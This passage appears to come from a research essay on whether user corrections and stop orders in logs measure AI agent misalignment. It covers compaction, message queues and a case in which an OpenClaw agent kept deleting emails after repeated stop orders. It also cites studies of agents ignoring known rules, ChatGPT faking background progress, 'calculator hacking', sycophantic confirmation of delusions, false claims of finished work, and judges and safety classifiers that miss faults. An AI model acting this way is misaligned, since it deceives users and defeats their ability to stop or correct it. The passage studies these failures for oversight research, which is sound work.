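Another measure is the number of actions the agent starts after the user tells it to stop. Researchers should also record the type of each action, since reading five more files does less harm than deleting one. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of tool calls through its public API appear irreversible, so an average over all actions would mostly reflect harmless ones.

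The third measure is how long the agent takes to stop, which includes the time before the model receives the instruction and the time it keeps acting afterward. Suppose a user types "stop" when the agent's current command has 40 seconds left to run, and the software gives the model the message only when the command ends. Five seconds after that, the agent starts a new deletion, which takes another five seconds, and then it stops. The total delay is 50 seconds, but the model had the message for only the last 10. A company could remove most of the delay by changing the software, without making the model any more obedient.

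Anthropic found that the median Claude Code turn lasts about 45 seconds, but that the longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months. If the software held messages until the end of a turn, a typical stop instruction would wait less than a minute, but one sent near the start of one of the longest turns would wait about 45 minutes.

### Innocent and technical explanations

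An agent may continue after a user objects because the action was already under way. *Steering queue* explains how this happens in OpenClaw, an open-source agent that people control through messaging apps. An ordinary message doesn't interrupt an action already running. If the model has requested several actions in sequence, the software lets the current one finish and can then skip the rest. The software launches parallel requests together and skips none of them. A user could therefore see several emails disappear after typing "stop" because the model had already requested the deletions in parallel.

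The message may also be waiting in a queue. OpenClaw's *Command queue* describes four settings for messages that arrive while the agent is working. "Steer", the current default, passes the message to the model at the next opportunity. "Followup" and "collect" hold it until the current run ends. "Interrupt" aborts the run. According to the documentation, a message can appear in the chat before the agent has received it, and asking the agent in ordinary language to stop doesn't confirm that anything has stopped. OpenClaw has a separate /stop command for that. *Steer or queue follow-up messages* describes a similar choice between steering and queuing for Replit's agent.

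Claude Code's session logs contain `queue-operation` records. *Claude Code transcript format* describes these as holding the text of a message that arrived while the agent was working. Pearce cautions in *Reading a Claude Code session, line by line* that lists of record types come from observation, because Anthropic doesn't publish a full one.

In long sessions, the agent may lose a user's instruction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text, called its context window. When a session exceeds that limit, the software replaces the older part with a summary (compaction). If the summary omits an instruction, the model no longer has it, although the user can still see it in the chat.

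Claude Code marks each compaction with a `compact_boundary` record. *Claude Code session continuation* (2026) describes a 21-hour session with five of these records. The software also sometimes continues a session in a new file that starts at a compaction, so a researcher who opened only that file would not see the original instruction. Apache SkyWalking's *Claude Code Glossary* calls the period between two compactions an epoch. Compaction didn't cause the breach if the instruction was given in the same epoch. Otherwise, the researcher has to read the summary to check whether it includes the instruction. I would still count a lost instruction as misalignment by the system as a whole, because the user never withdrew it, but it isn't evidence that the model disregards what it has read.

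Other repeated corrections come from disagreement about an instruction's scope. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts an instruction to add no dependencies (outside code that a program relies on) "for this refactor only" with one that applies throughout a project. Many users don't specify either, and no log field shows which they meant. The paper's automatic checks can return "unknown" when the evidence is insufficient, without counting it as compliance, and log studies could do the same.

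Finally, the user may have allowed the action later. Baumann and colleagues found a group of users they call "mind changers", who redirect the agent's goals during a session. Permission records can help identify later approvals. Anthropic documents a `tool_decision` event that records whether an action was accepted or rejected and where the decision came from. If a user writes "don't delete anything" and then approves a particular deletion, the instruction no longer covers that deletion. An automatic approval from a settings file doesn't show that the user changed their mind, because they may have chosen the setting long before giving the instruction. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, a shared `prompt.id` links each action to the message that triggered it, according to Anthropic's *Monitor Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*.

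The following table shows how a researcher might use these fields:

| Explanation | Evidence in the log | How to count it |
|---|---|---|
| The action was already under way | Its `event.timestamp` or `event.sequence` (a running count of events) comes before the stop | Not a breach |
| The message was waiting | A `queue-operation` record, and no sign that the model received the message before it acted | A software failure |
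| The agent lost the instruction | A `compact_boundary` between instruction and breach, and a summary that omits the instruction | A lost instruction |
| The scope was unclear | Only the user's wording | Unclear |
| The user later allowed the action | A `tool_decision` of "accept" that came from the user, or a later message giving permission | Not a breach |
| None of these | The model had the instruction before it chose the action | An ignored instruction |

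These explanations could change the result substantially. In the invented log, suppose that 12 of the 30 repeats involved a waiting message, 8 an action already under way, and 3 an action the user had later allowed. That would leave 7 ignored instructions, reducing the rate from 15.8% to 3.7% of the 190 stops.

Even good logs can leave it unclear when the model received a message. For one of the coding agents that OpenClaw can run, its documentation says that a message in the saved transcript doesn't prove that the model has read it. Many public chat logs also lack permission records, and a researcher with only the chat would struggle to tell most of the cases in the table apart.

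### The inbox deletion of February 2026

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and sent it instructions from her phone. According to her account, which Willison (2026) reproduces, she asked it to look through an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting emails anyway.

Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same procedure had worked for weeks on a test inbox. Yue explained that her real inbox was so large it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her original instruction.

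According to Willison's description of Yue's screenshot, Yue asked the agent at 6:00 pm what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent kept running commands, one of which included the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini and, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, killed the processes by hand.

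By the measures above, this is one stop instruction with two repeats and at least two minutes of further activity. Tom's Hardware counts only two orders to stop, so even a well-documented case can produce different totals. The screenshot doesn't show how many deletions began after 6:01. No one knows how long the agent would have taken to stop by itself, because Yue shut it down.

Compaction can explain why the agent started deleting without approval, but it probably doesn't explain why the agent kept going, because the later orders were new. The message queue might explain that. OpenSkyNet's *Command Queue* (2026), a copy of OpenClaw's documentation from January, lists "collect" as the default setting at the time. With that setting, the software would have held Yue's messages until the run ended, and the model might not have received any of them before she killed the run. Which setting she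 used is unknown.

Yue's wording may also have mattered. Tom's Hardware reports that commenters told her OpenClaw treated a plain "stop" as a command. According to the release notes (OpenClaw, 2026), the next day's version added "stop openclaw" and the exact phrase "do not do that" to the list of stop commands, which suggests that the software had previously handled both as ordinary messages. "Stop don't do anything" isn't among the phrases in the notes, and the software still requires a stop phrase to be the whole message.

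It seems more likely that the software failed to deliver the orders than that the model read them and carried on. The case is therefore weak evidence on whether the model obeys an order to stop, though it shows a lot about whether the user could stop the agent. The model still made some bad choices. It labelled one of its commands a "Nuclear option", and a cautious agent would have asked before running it, even without being told to.

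Accounts also differ on how much was lost. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it tried to delete emails. The "nuclear" command targeted messages from before 15 February that weren't on a list to keep. Ahmed (2026) reports in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* that Yue's post had close to 10 million views by early March, but one famous case can't show how often agents ignore orders to stop.

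### When the agent has the instruction and still doesn't follow it

Lost and undelivered messages don't explain every repeat. Zhou and colleagues tested whether coding agents follow a user's past corrections when they have access to them. They extracted 142 records from 32 long transcripts. Each record pairs a correction with behaviour that violated it. One example, paraphrased, is "You left debug files again. Clean them before stopping."

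They turned 19 of these records into test tasks, choosing preferences that had caused trouble more than once. They removed the preference from each task's prompt and wrote 29 checks, such as whether the agent had cleaned up its temporary files. The other 123 records supplied the material for the memory system and the checked rules. Six models then attempted the tasks under five conditions:

| What the agent had | Checks passed |
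|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Mem0, a memory system that retrieved up to five past corrections | 42.5% |
| All 29 rules in plain language | 55.0% |
| Only the rules relevant to the task | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules, plus explicit criteria for checking the agent's work against them | 70.1% |

Agents given no rules failed 68.4% of the checks, but they weren't disobeying, because they had never received the corrections. An agent without long-term memory is in the same position at the start of every session, so if a user has to repeat last week's correction, it is because the agent has no memory of it. Researchers should therefore report repeats within a session separately from repeats across sessions.

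Even with all the rules in view, agents failed 45% of the checks, so access to the rules removed only about a third of the failures. Zhou and colleagues describe agents that acknowledged a correction, or even repeated the rule in their plan, and then didn't follow it. Others recognized the preference but treated it as less important than finishing the task. These failures are much closer to ignored instructions than anything the inbox case establishes.

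Adding explicit checks raised compliance by 16 percentage points compared with showing only the relevant rules, which suggests that many of the failures were avoidable. Showing only the relevant rules instead of all of them made a negligible difference. With 29 checks and six models, one percentage point is only about two results.

The 45% failure rate doesn't apply to users in general. All the transcripts came from one person's work over about two months, and Zhou and colleagues selected preferences that agents had repeatedly violated. They chose a single user so that differences between people's preferences wouldn't affect the comparison.

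In larger experiments, three simulated users corrected agents on one set of tasks, and the agents then worked on new tasks without further corrections. On the ClawArena benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol violated at least one preference in every round when it had no long-term memory. With the full TellOnce system, which learns rules from corrections and checks the agent's work against them, it did so in 39.2% of rounds. Its task completion score rose only from 77.8 to 78.5, so a benchmark that measured only task completion would have missed nearly all of the improvement.

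## Do users' reactions match independent judgements of misbehaviour?

When a user tells an agent to stop and it carries on, the agent has plainly done something wrong, but most user reactions are harder to interpret. To test whether reactions track misalignment in general, researchers can label a set of conversations for misalignment without seeing how the users reacted, then compare the labels with the reactions.

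A comparison of users' reactions with independent judgements should measure both precision (the share of complaints that point to real misbehaviour) and recall (the share of misbehaviour that users complain about). If people complained only when an agent deleted their files, nearly every complaint would point to real misbehaviour, but almost all other misbehaviour would go unreported.

Hiding the user's reaction matters because it can sway the person or model doing the labelling. Someone who has read "this deleted all my data" will look harder for a flaw in the code than someone who has read "thanks". OpenAI already has a labelling method that avoids this problem. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They cut real conversations off after a user's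 message and had an unreleased model write the next reply. GPT-5 then checked that reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about tool use. No user saw the reply, so there was no reaction to sway GPT-5's labels.

Williams and colleagues wanted to forecast how often a new model would misbehave, not to test users' reactions. But applying the same graders to real replies and comparing the labels with each user's next message would be close to the ideal test.

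Even in the ideal test, a labeller who can't see the user's reaction may pass a reply that the user was right to reject, because that reaction may be the only evidence of what the user meant.

### Worsening sentiment in ChatGPT conversations

Sheahan's study at OpenAI is the closest thing to a large published test. AI judges searched past ChatGPT conversations, only from users whose settings allowed it, for signs that the user's mood had worsened. Each time they found such a sign, they checked whether misaligned behaviour by ChatGPT might explain the change. They then grouped the problems by theme.

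Worsening sentiment differs from correction. It includes cases where a person asks for advice and grows more discouraged without complaining. It probably leaves out many calm corrections, such as the programmer's message about 16:9 slides.

The main result is that conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec. Some violations were to be expected, since OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that the company's production models do not yet fully reflect it. Sheahan also describes seven cases:

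| What ChatGPT did | What the user's messages contained | Verdict under the Model Spec |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote an Excel macro that deleted whole rows, when the user may have meant only certain cells | A surprised report that all their data had gone | Minor violation |
| Named the wrong earthquake, citing out-of-date sources, and insisted it was right | Repeated doubts from someone who had just felt a strong one | Violation |
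| Promised to work in the background, which it couldn't do, and made up progress | Frustration after hours of waiting | Violation |
| Guaranteed that its prompts would get past another service's content filter | Frustration when they didn't | Violation |
| Kept ending its messages with the same offer, over eight turns | A request to stop | Borderline |
| Helped a user who wanted to make a girl cry | Anxiety about whether she would reply | Violation |
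| Polished a message asking someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams | Distress, in the drafts meant for the other person | Probably none, though the user was breaking OpenAI's usage policy |

In the first five cases, users were reacting to the behaviour that the judge found wrong. The Excel case is the best argument for using reactions, because the macro fit one reading of the request and only the user's reply showed that reading was wrong. In the last two cases, the judge found the problem partly by luck. The user who wanted to make a girl cry was upset about not hearing from her, not about the advice. Sheahan calls the gift-card case "a fortunate catch", because the judge mistook the pleading in the drafts for the user's own distress.

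Sheahan also used the method to compare three models. GPT-5's problems more often involved its tone, which was less colloquial than GPT-4o's, but it made fewer untrue statements and was better at handling requests that broke OpenAI's content policies. GPT-5.1 improved on GPT-5 in following instructions, conversational flow, honesty and correctness. These differences match release notes, internal tests and comments on social media. The match with internal tests is the most useful, because people who complain on social media are also users and may dislike the same things for the same reasons. A method that looks for bad moods would also be expected to find faults such as a cold tone.

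In a separate experiment to test the judges, Sheahan built a set of conversations from real use and from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke bad behaviour. The set included more problem cases than ordinary use would contain. Judges rated the severity of each problem from 0 to 7. GPT-5's ratings were closest to those of human experts, followed by o3's and then those of the older o1. GPT-5 was also the best at finding real problems without raising false alarms. These results are a good reason to trust newer judges more than older ones, but they don't measure how well users' moods agree with the judges or the experts.

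Sheahan says that AIs review millions of conversations in several languages, but doesn't report how often the user's mood worsened, or how common violations were when it did and when it didn't. Sheahan also doesn't say whether the judges could see the user's reaction when deciding if a conversation contained a violation. In the seven cases they clearly could, because they quoted the reaction as evidence.

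This last omission is the most serious. Suppose that violations occur in 2% of conversations, whether or not the user's mood worsens. If seeing an upset user leads judges to report violations in another 2% of the conversations where mood worsens, violations will appear twice as common there. The apparent ratio could be even higher if judges also overlooked violations in conversations where nobody seemed upset.

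### What "twice as likely" amounts to

Even if the ratio is exactly right, it leaves most violations out of reach. The following numbers are invented, because Sheahan gives no rates. Suppose sentiment worsens in 10% of chats, and that 4% of those chats and 2% of the rest contain violations. In 10,000 chats, that means:

| | With a violation | Without | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment worsened | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |
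| Sentiment did not worsen | 180 | 8,820 | 9,000 |
| All chats | 220 | 9,780 | 10,000 |

The signal reaches 40 of the 220 violations, or 18%. Of the 1,000 chats it flags, 96% contain no violation.

The 18% doesn't depend on how common violations are. If *p* is the share of chats that worsen and violations are twice as common in them, then

share of violations reached = 2*p* / (1 + *p*)

With *p* at 10%, this is 0.2 / 1.1, or 18%. If only 1% of chats worsened, the signal would cover 2% of violations. A third of all chats would have to worsen for it to cover half of them. If *p* stayed at 10%, violations would have to be 81 times as common in worsened chats as in other chats for the signal to cover 90% of them.

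The 96% figure depends on how common violations are. If 40% of worsened chats and 20% of the others contained violations, 60% of worsened chats would contain none, but the signal would still flag only 18% of violations.

A weak signal can still save time. In the invented example, someone who read 1,000 flagged chats would find 40 violations, compared with about 22 in 1,000 chats chosen at random. That gain is worthwhile for someone looking for new kinds of failure, as Sheahan was. The signal is much less useful for estimating how often a model misbehaves, because 82% of the violations are in unflagged chats, which nobody would read.

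The users in the other 960 flagged chats may have had good reasons to be unhappy. Some will have received bad news, and others will have met faults the Spec doesn't mention. Many negative reactions also express a personal wish. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had a model classify negative feedback from real chats by whether it should apply to everyone who asks the same question. The model classified only 47.9% of it that way. Their example of feedback that shouldn't apply to everyone is a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. A human reviewer agreed with 86% of the 165 classifications they checked. The test wasn't blind, because the model could see the feedback when it decided, but the result suggests that roughly half of apparent criticism doesn't point to a fault the AI could have avoided.

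### Failures that users never mention

The second direction of the test concerns silent failures. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English WildChat conversations. The model found some kind of failure in 62,557. The user gave no overt sign of a problem in 79% of these, reacted in 12%, and reacted to some problems but missed others in the remaining 9%.

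Potts and Sudhof conclude that a monitor looking for overt signs of failure would catch 12% of failures. Such a monitor would presumably also flag the mixed conversations, which raises the figure to 21%. More importantly, in 63% of the sampled conversations the user wrote nothing after the first reply. Among the rest, where a correction was possible, 50% of failures were invisible. The 50% figure is the fairer one to compare with correction rates, though a company that wants to know about all its failures can't ignore the users who left after one reply.

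The definition of failure is also much broader than misalignment. It covers wrong answers, missed goals and conversations that end without resolving the user's problem. Potts and Sudhof call this last type "the walkaway", and it is the most common of their eight kinds of invisible failure. But satisfied users also often leave without saying so, and a judge can only guess from the quality of the last reply whether the user left satisfied.

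The labels weren't independent of users' reactions either. Three models first tagged each turn for 63 signals, 13 of which described the user's behaviour, such as correcting the AI or expressing frustration. Opus 4.6 then read only a summary of those tags and decided whether the conversation had failed. A user's complaint could therefore make Opus 4.6 more likely to label a conversation a failure, which would make visible failures look more common than they are. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed well when they labelled conversations from these summaries (kappa 0.84), but less well when they read the conversations themselves (0.62). They probably agreed more on the summaries partly because both models read the same ones.

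To see whether newer models' failures are invisible as often, Potts and Sudhof had four of these models answer 2,000 opening requests from the earlier conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, which is encouraging. Nearly all the remaining failures were invisible, but we can learn very little from that because each test ended with the model's first reply, so no user could object.

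Some users react to an AI's failures much less often than others. *A paradox of AI fluency* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) sorted about 21,000 WildChat conversations by how skilfully the user worked with the AI. The most skilled users had failures in 64% of their conversations, and 22.1% of those failures were invisible, meaning the user did not visibly react. The least skilled had failures in 24%, but 85.6% of those were invisible. So the most skilled users reacted to a failure in about 50 of every 100 conversations, and the least skilled in about 3.

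Part of this difference follows from the definitions. Users were rated as highly skilled if they refined and questioned the AI's answers, and as less skilled if they passively accepted them, so the skilled group consists largely of people who speak up. Skilled users also brought harder tasks. Still, the result shows that one can conclude little from the silence of people who accept whatever they get.

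People accept false answers partly because checking them takes effort. Participants in *Feedback by Design* (2026), a study of why people seldom give chatbots useful feedback, relied on gut feeling or skipped checking. When the chatbot kept drifting from what they wanted, some gave up instead of explaining it more precisely.

Other false claims are hard to catch even for careful users. GPT-5.1 introduced a behaviour that OpenAI calls "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for information. If the answer is right, the user has no reason to complain. Williams and colleagues measured it in 35.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 turns. Their graders could read the model's private reasoning, which ChatGPT's users can't. A log study that started from corrections would probably have missed this behaviour, but an automated audit of simulated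 replies would have found it before release.

People also fix faults without saying so, as programmers do when they rewrite an agent's code themselves. Tang and colleagues' count of episodes leaves out these fixes.

Sometimes no user is present to notice misbehaviour. An agent that works overnight receives no corrections until morning, and when one AI system instructs another, there may be no person in the conversation. Potts and Sudhof expect most AI interactions to be between AI systems before long. A correction rate of zero in such logs would not be evidence of good behaviour. Even when people are watching, they report only some incidents. According to AI News, OpenAI's automated monitor for its internal coding agents found every incident that employees had reported, along with others they hadn't.

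### Conversations that users liked

The silent failures above leave no trace in a count of user reactions. Others leave a misleading one, because users enjoy them. The best evidence comes from an Anthropic study of conversations in which Claude might weaken people's grip on their own beliefs and decisions. In Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, the researchers call this "disempowerment potential" and divide it into three kinds:

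- Reality distortion: the conversation could give the user false beliefs, as when Claude confirms a delusion about government surveillance.
- Value judgement distortion: the user hands moral judgements to Claude, such as whether they are a good person.
- Action distortion: the user hands over personal decisions or actions, for example by sending a partner a message that Claude wrote.

Claude Opus 4.5 rated the severity of each kind in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025, after a smaller model had filtered out irrelevant ones. Anthropic estimates that severe cases occurred in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgements and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at around 8%.

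Users rarely objected to reality distortion. In its most common pattern, they asked Claude to confirm a belief, got confirmation, and built further on the belief. In one group of conversations, Claude told people that ordinary events such as technical glitches proved that someone was stalking them, using words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Users also rarely objected when Claude passed moral judgement, but did so somewhat more often when it told them what to do.

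The people with the most reason to object were often not in the conversation. Claude frequently made claims about what someone else thought or felt, or called a user's partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing only the user's side.

To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than the average conversation, and this was true of all three kinds. (OpenAI had run into a similar problem in 2025, when it trained a model partly on thumbs ratings and made it more flattering, as Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes.)

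When a conversation contained signs that the distortion had actually happened, ratings fell below average if users appeared to have acted against their own values or adopted judgements that weren't really theirs. Some of these users had sent messages Claude drafted and came back to say "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition". Ratings stayed above average if users had come to believe something false.

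The low ratings aren't surprising, because the researchers often recognized these cases by the user's expressions of regret. They would not have counted someone who regretted a message but never returned to the chat. Ratings of false beliefs are more informative, because a person convinced by a false claim doesn't know that anything went wrong and may be grateful for the claim.

The definitions may also explain some of the high ratings. A conversation scores highly for value judgement or action distortion partly because the user defers to Claude, and people who defer may also give generous ratings. Reality distortion is a better test because its definition mostly describes what Claude did.

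The user ratings have other weaknesses. They apply to whole conversations, so a user may have liked the earlier help and not the flattery. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a franker reply. Anthropic points out that people who leave ratings may not be typical, and that they tend to rate conversations that were unusually good or bad. The judge's ratings were also imprecise. More than 95% fell within one level of a human's, but there were only four levels, so the judge could easily have put a conversation that a human called mild in the moderate group.

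Despite these problems, the study is strong evidence against treating user approval as a sign of alignment. Users gave the affected conversations better than average ratings, when the ratings should have been average if users were insensitive to this kind of misbehaviour. A company that replaced a flattering model with a more honest one might therefore see its ratings fall.

### Faults that independent judges miss

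When a user objects and an independent judge finds nothing wrong, either of them may be mistaken. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested how far judges can be trusted. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to 500 difficult questions, mostly about programming and mathematics. Another model then wrote four faulty versions of each answer, each with a single error planted in a different way, for a total of 2,000. For example, one error removed the condition from an instruction to delete inactive users from a database, so that it would delete every user.

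A model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with feedback explaining how to fix the error and once without. Finally, Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the two revisions and chose the better one or declared a tie. In some cases, only the revision written with feedback had fixed the error, so the judge should always have chosen it:

| Source of the feedback | Model that wrote the revisions | Cases | Judge chose the fixed answer |
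|---|---|---|---|
| Written for planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% |
| Written for planted errors | Qwen3-8B, a small model | 574 | 80.9% |
| Real users | Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34% |
| Real users | Qwen3-8B | 274 | 54% |

The results for real users are less certain because a model also judged which revisions had fixed the problem, and its judgements agreed only weakly with a human's on real conversations (kappa 0.24). Agreement was good on planted errors (0.81), so the first two rows are more reliable.

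The judge could spot the errors under easier conditions. When it compared an original answer with the same answer containing a planted error, it chose the original at least 96% of the time. The two revisions differed in many other ways, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the judge tended to favour improvements in style over corrections of substance. Choosing between two answers is a different task from checking a single conversation against a list of rules, so these percentages can't serve as error rates for Sheahan's judges or for those of Williams and colleagues.

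When Gemini 3 Flash acted as the judge, it was worse at recognizing errors that it couldn't fix by itself. It was right in 87.7% of cases where it had fixed the planted error unaided, but in only 72.2% of cases where it had needed feedback. If a company uses one of its models to check another with similar abilities, the judge may miss the same mistakes the first model made, and users may be the only ones who catch them.

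A programmer who uses coding agents every day ran a more direct but very small test. They searched their own logs for moments when they had corrected an agent, and confirmed 95 cases of misalignment in 29 sessions. They then removed the corrections and asked Claude Haiku, a small model, whether anything was going wrong, and it identified 45 of the 95 cases.

Haiku did best when the agent's own words revealed the misbehaviour. It caught all five cases in which an agent blamed its failures on old bugs or unreliable tests, and 16 of the 28 in which an agent claimed to have finished when it hadn't. It caught only 9 of 27 cases in which the agent overlooked the project's documentation, and 2 of 9 in which the agent's design broke the project's established patterns.

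All the cases come from one person, who also devised the categories and decided what counted as misalignment. Because every case was a known failure, the test can't measure how often Haiku would raise a false alarm. A larger model might do much better, but it could still miss code that breaks a project's conventions, because such code can look normal to anyone who doesn't know them. A judge that labels conversations without seeing the user's reaction needs the project's documentation, or it will approve work that the user had good reason to reject.

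## Why correction rates change when the model does not

If users correct an AI in 11% of turns one month and 10% the next, it is tempting to conclude that the model has improved. But the rate can also fall because people have stopped checking the AI's work, or because they are bringing it easier tasks. A simple formula separates these possibilities:

correction rate = *m·n·v* + (1 − *m*)·*s*

Here *m* is the share of the AI's turns that are misaligned, *n* is the chance that the user notices a misaligned turn, and *v* is the chance that a user who notices speaks up. *s* is the rate at which users correct turns for reasons other than misalignment.

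Suppose *m* is 4%, *n* is 50%, *v* is 60% and *s* is 10%. In 10,000 turns, 400 are misaligned, and users correct 120 of those. They also correct 960 of the other 9,600. The total is 1,080 corrections, or 10.8% of turns, and only one correction in nine points to misalignment. (The formula ignores users who miss a real fault and complain about something else in the same reply. Including them would add about 0.3 percentage points.)

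The following table shows what happens when one number changes and the others stay the same:

| Change | Correction rate |
|---|---|
| None | 10.8% |
| The model makes half as many errors (*m* = 2%) | 10.4% |
| Users notice more errors (*n* = 80%) | 11.5% |
| Users notice fewer errors (*n* = 30%) | 10.3% |
| Users make slightly fewer corrections without misalignment (*s* = 9%) | 9.8% |

Halving the model's errors lowers the correction rate by less than half a point. A model that makes as many errors but hides them better would have a slightly lower correction rate than one that makes half as many.

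A researcher could try to calculate *m* from the correction rate by solving the formula for *m*, which gives *m* = (rate − *s*) / (*nv* − *s*), or 4% in this example. The formula has the same form as the one for correcting a classifier's errors, with the user as a classifier that catches 30% of misaligned turns and wrongly flags 10% of the others. But a researcher who thought *s* was 9% would get 8.6%, and one who thought it was 11% would get −1.1%. Researchers probably couldn't know *s* that precisely without reading a large number of turns.

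Even *m* can change while the model stays the same, because it depends on what people ask for. Williams and colleagues tracked kinds of misbehaviour across several ChatGPT models. For the median kind, the rate varied more while one model was in use than it changed from one model to the next, although the largest changes came between models. OpenAI also updated the models' standing instructions while each model was in use, so changes in what people asked for may explain only part of the variation.

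### Corrections with no misalignment behind them

Some users change their minds. In the first release of SWE-chat, Baumann and colleagues classed users as mind changers in 5% of vibe coding sessions and 10% of other sessions. Vibe coding grew from about 20% of sessions to over 40% in three months. If the 5% and 10% rates had stayed constant, that growth alone would have cut the share of all sessions with mind changers from 9% to 8%. This effect is small, as is the effect of halving *m* in the table.

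Other users are wrong when they correct the model, and log studies rarely measure how often this happens. Baumann and colleagues, for example, instruct their judge to assess whether the user is pushing back, but not whether the user is right. Mistaken corrections may become a larger share of the total as models improve. In the example above, halving the model's errors raises the share of corrections that don't reflect misalignment from 89% to 94%, even though users are no more likely to object to a good answer.

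Users may also get angry when a model properly refuses a request. Refusals explained little of the negative feedback in the chats that Liu and colleagues studied, but the effect could be larger when a company tightens its rules. If a model starts to refuse another 2% of requests, and half of those users object, the correction rate rises by one percentage point. The new rule's benefit may barely lower the rate. Williams and colleagues compared nine kinds of disallowed content across models. Sexual content was the most common, and GPT-5.4 produced it in about 110 of every 100,000 turns. Even if users had complained about every one of those turns, eliminating them would lower the correction rate by only 0.11 percentage points.

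Vague requests, by contrast, affect *m*, because misreading one can be real misalignment by the standard of intentions. Tang and colleagues found an important gap in the user's request in 44% of the episodes where an agent misread the user's intent. One user asked "could we paginate?" and the agent built a page that loaded more items as the user scrolled. The user then asked how to get to the next page. A company could prevent some of these misunderstandings by having users fill in details on a form, and its correction rate would fall without any change to the model.

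### Who notices and who speaks up

New Claude Code users interrupt it less often than experienced users do (5% of turns compared with 9%). At those rates, an increase in newcomers' share of turns from 20% to 60% would lower interruptions from 8.2% of turns to 6.6%, even if nobody changed their behaviour. A product attracting many new customers may therefore seem to be improving.

There is much less evidence about language and culture. Dingemanse and colleagues found the same basic ways of asking for clarification in 12 languages, so people everywhere may have similar ways to clear up misunderstandings. That doesn't show that they are equally willing to tell a machine it is wrong. SWE-chat can't settle this because its prompts are mostly in English. A company that opens its service in a new country should expect *v* and *s* to change, but it can't reliably predict by how much.

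Longer sessions give users more opportunities to correct the model. Tang and colleagues report that the longest 5% of sessions have at least 59 user turns on the command line and at least 25 in code editors. If users correct 5% of turns, and each turn is independent, 14% of three-turn sessions contain a correction, compared with 72% of 25-turn sessions and 95% of 59-turn sessions. Measuring corrections per turn avoids this effect of session length.

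Users may correct a model less often as a session goes on because their attention fades. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers had to approve an agent's commands. In each session, the researchers replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. Testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. If users' attention to ordinary errors declines in a similar way, a model could seem to improve during a session even if it makes just as many errors.

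### Automatic approval in Claude Code

The experiment was part of Anthropic's case for making automatic approval, or "auto mode", the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Anthropic made the change on 14 August 2026. In auto mode, a classifier checks each action and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would get the same default.

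The switch to auto mode could move the correction rate in either direction. Users had been refusing 3% of approval requests, so a session with 10 user turns and 60 requests would have included about two refusals. If a study counts refusals as corrections, most of those corrections would disappear under auto mode. If it counts only chat messages, corrections might increase, because a user who would once have refused a command can now only interrupt or complain afterwards.

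The classifier also stops some harmful actions before they run. In the experiment, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers may have been less careful than real users because they were working in a test environment, with no project of their own to lose. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, agrees that people tire of confirming actions, but points out that the classifier would still miss 11% of the dangerous commands, which users in auto mode would discover only after the commands had run. Still, if the classifier works well, users will have fewer harmful actions to correct, and the product will be safer even though the model is the same.

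Auto mode also lets the agent do more in each turn, which can raise the correction rate. If an agent makes a mistake in one of every 100 actions and takes five actions per turn, about 5% of its turns contain a mistake. If it takes 15 actions per turn, about 14% do. If users correct the same share of faulty turns as before, the correction rate almost triples.

Anthropic's announcement doesn't give correction rates from before and after the switch, and a simple comparison of the two periods would be hard to interpret because some users had already chosen a different default and kept it, and a quarter of interactive sessions already started in a mode that skips permission checks. Enterprise customers did not get the new default in August, so they could serve as a comparison group. If corrections fell by two points on Team plans and by half a point among Enterprise customers over the same weeks,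 auto mode might explain the remaining 1.5 points. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

A product can also encourage corrections by making them easy. When Claude Code presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time. In the first release of SWE-chat, 32% of interruptions came when the agent's last action was leaving its planning mode. Rejecting a plan takes less effort than undoing finished work, so a company that shows more plans might raise its correction rate while saving users time.

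### When people bring harder work

Better models can also make the correction rate rise, because people trust them with harder tasks. Suppose a new model does better on both easy and hard tasks, but hard tasks grow from 20% of use to 60%:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
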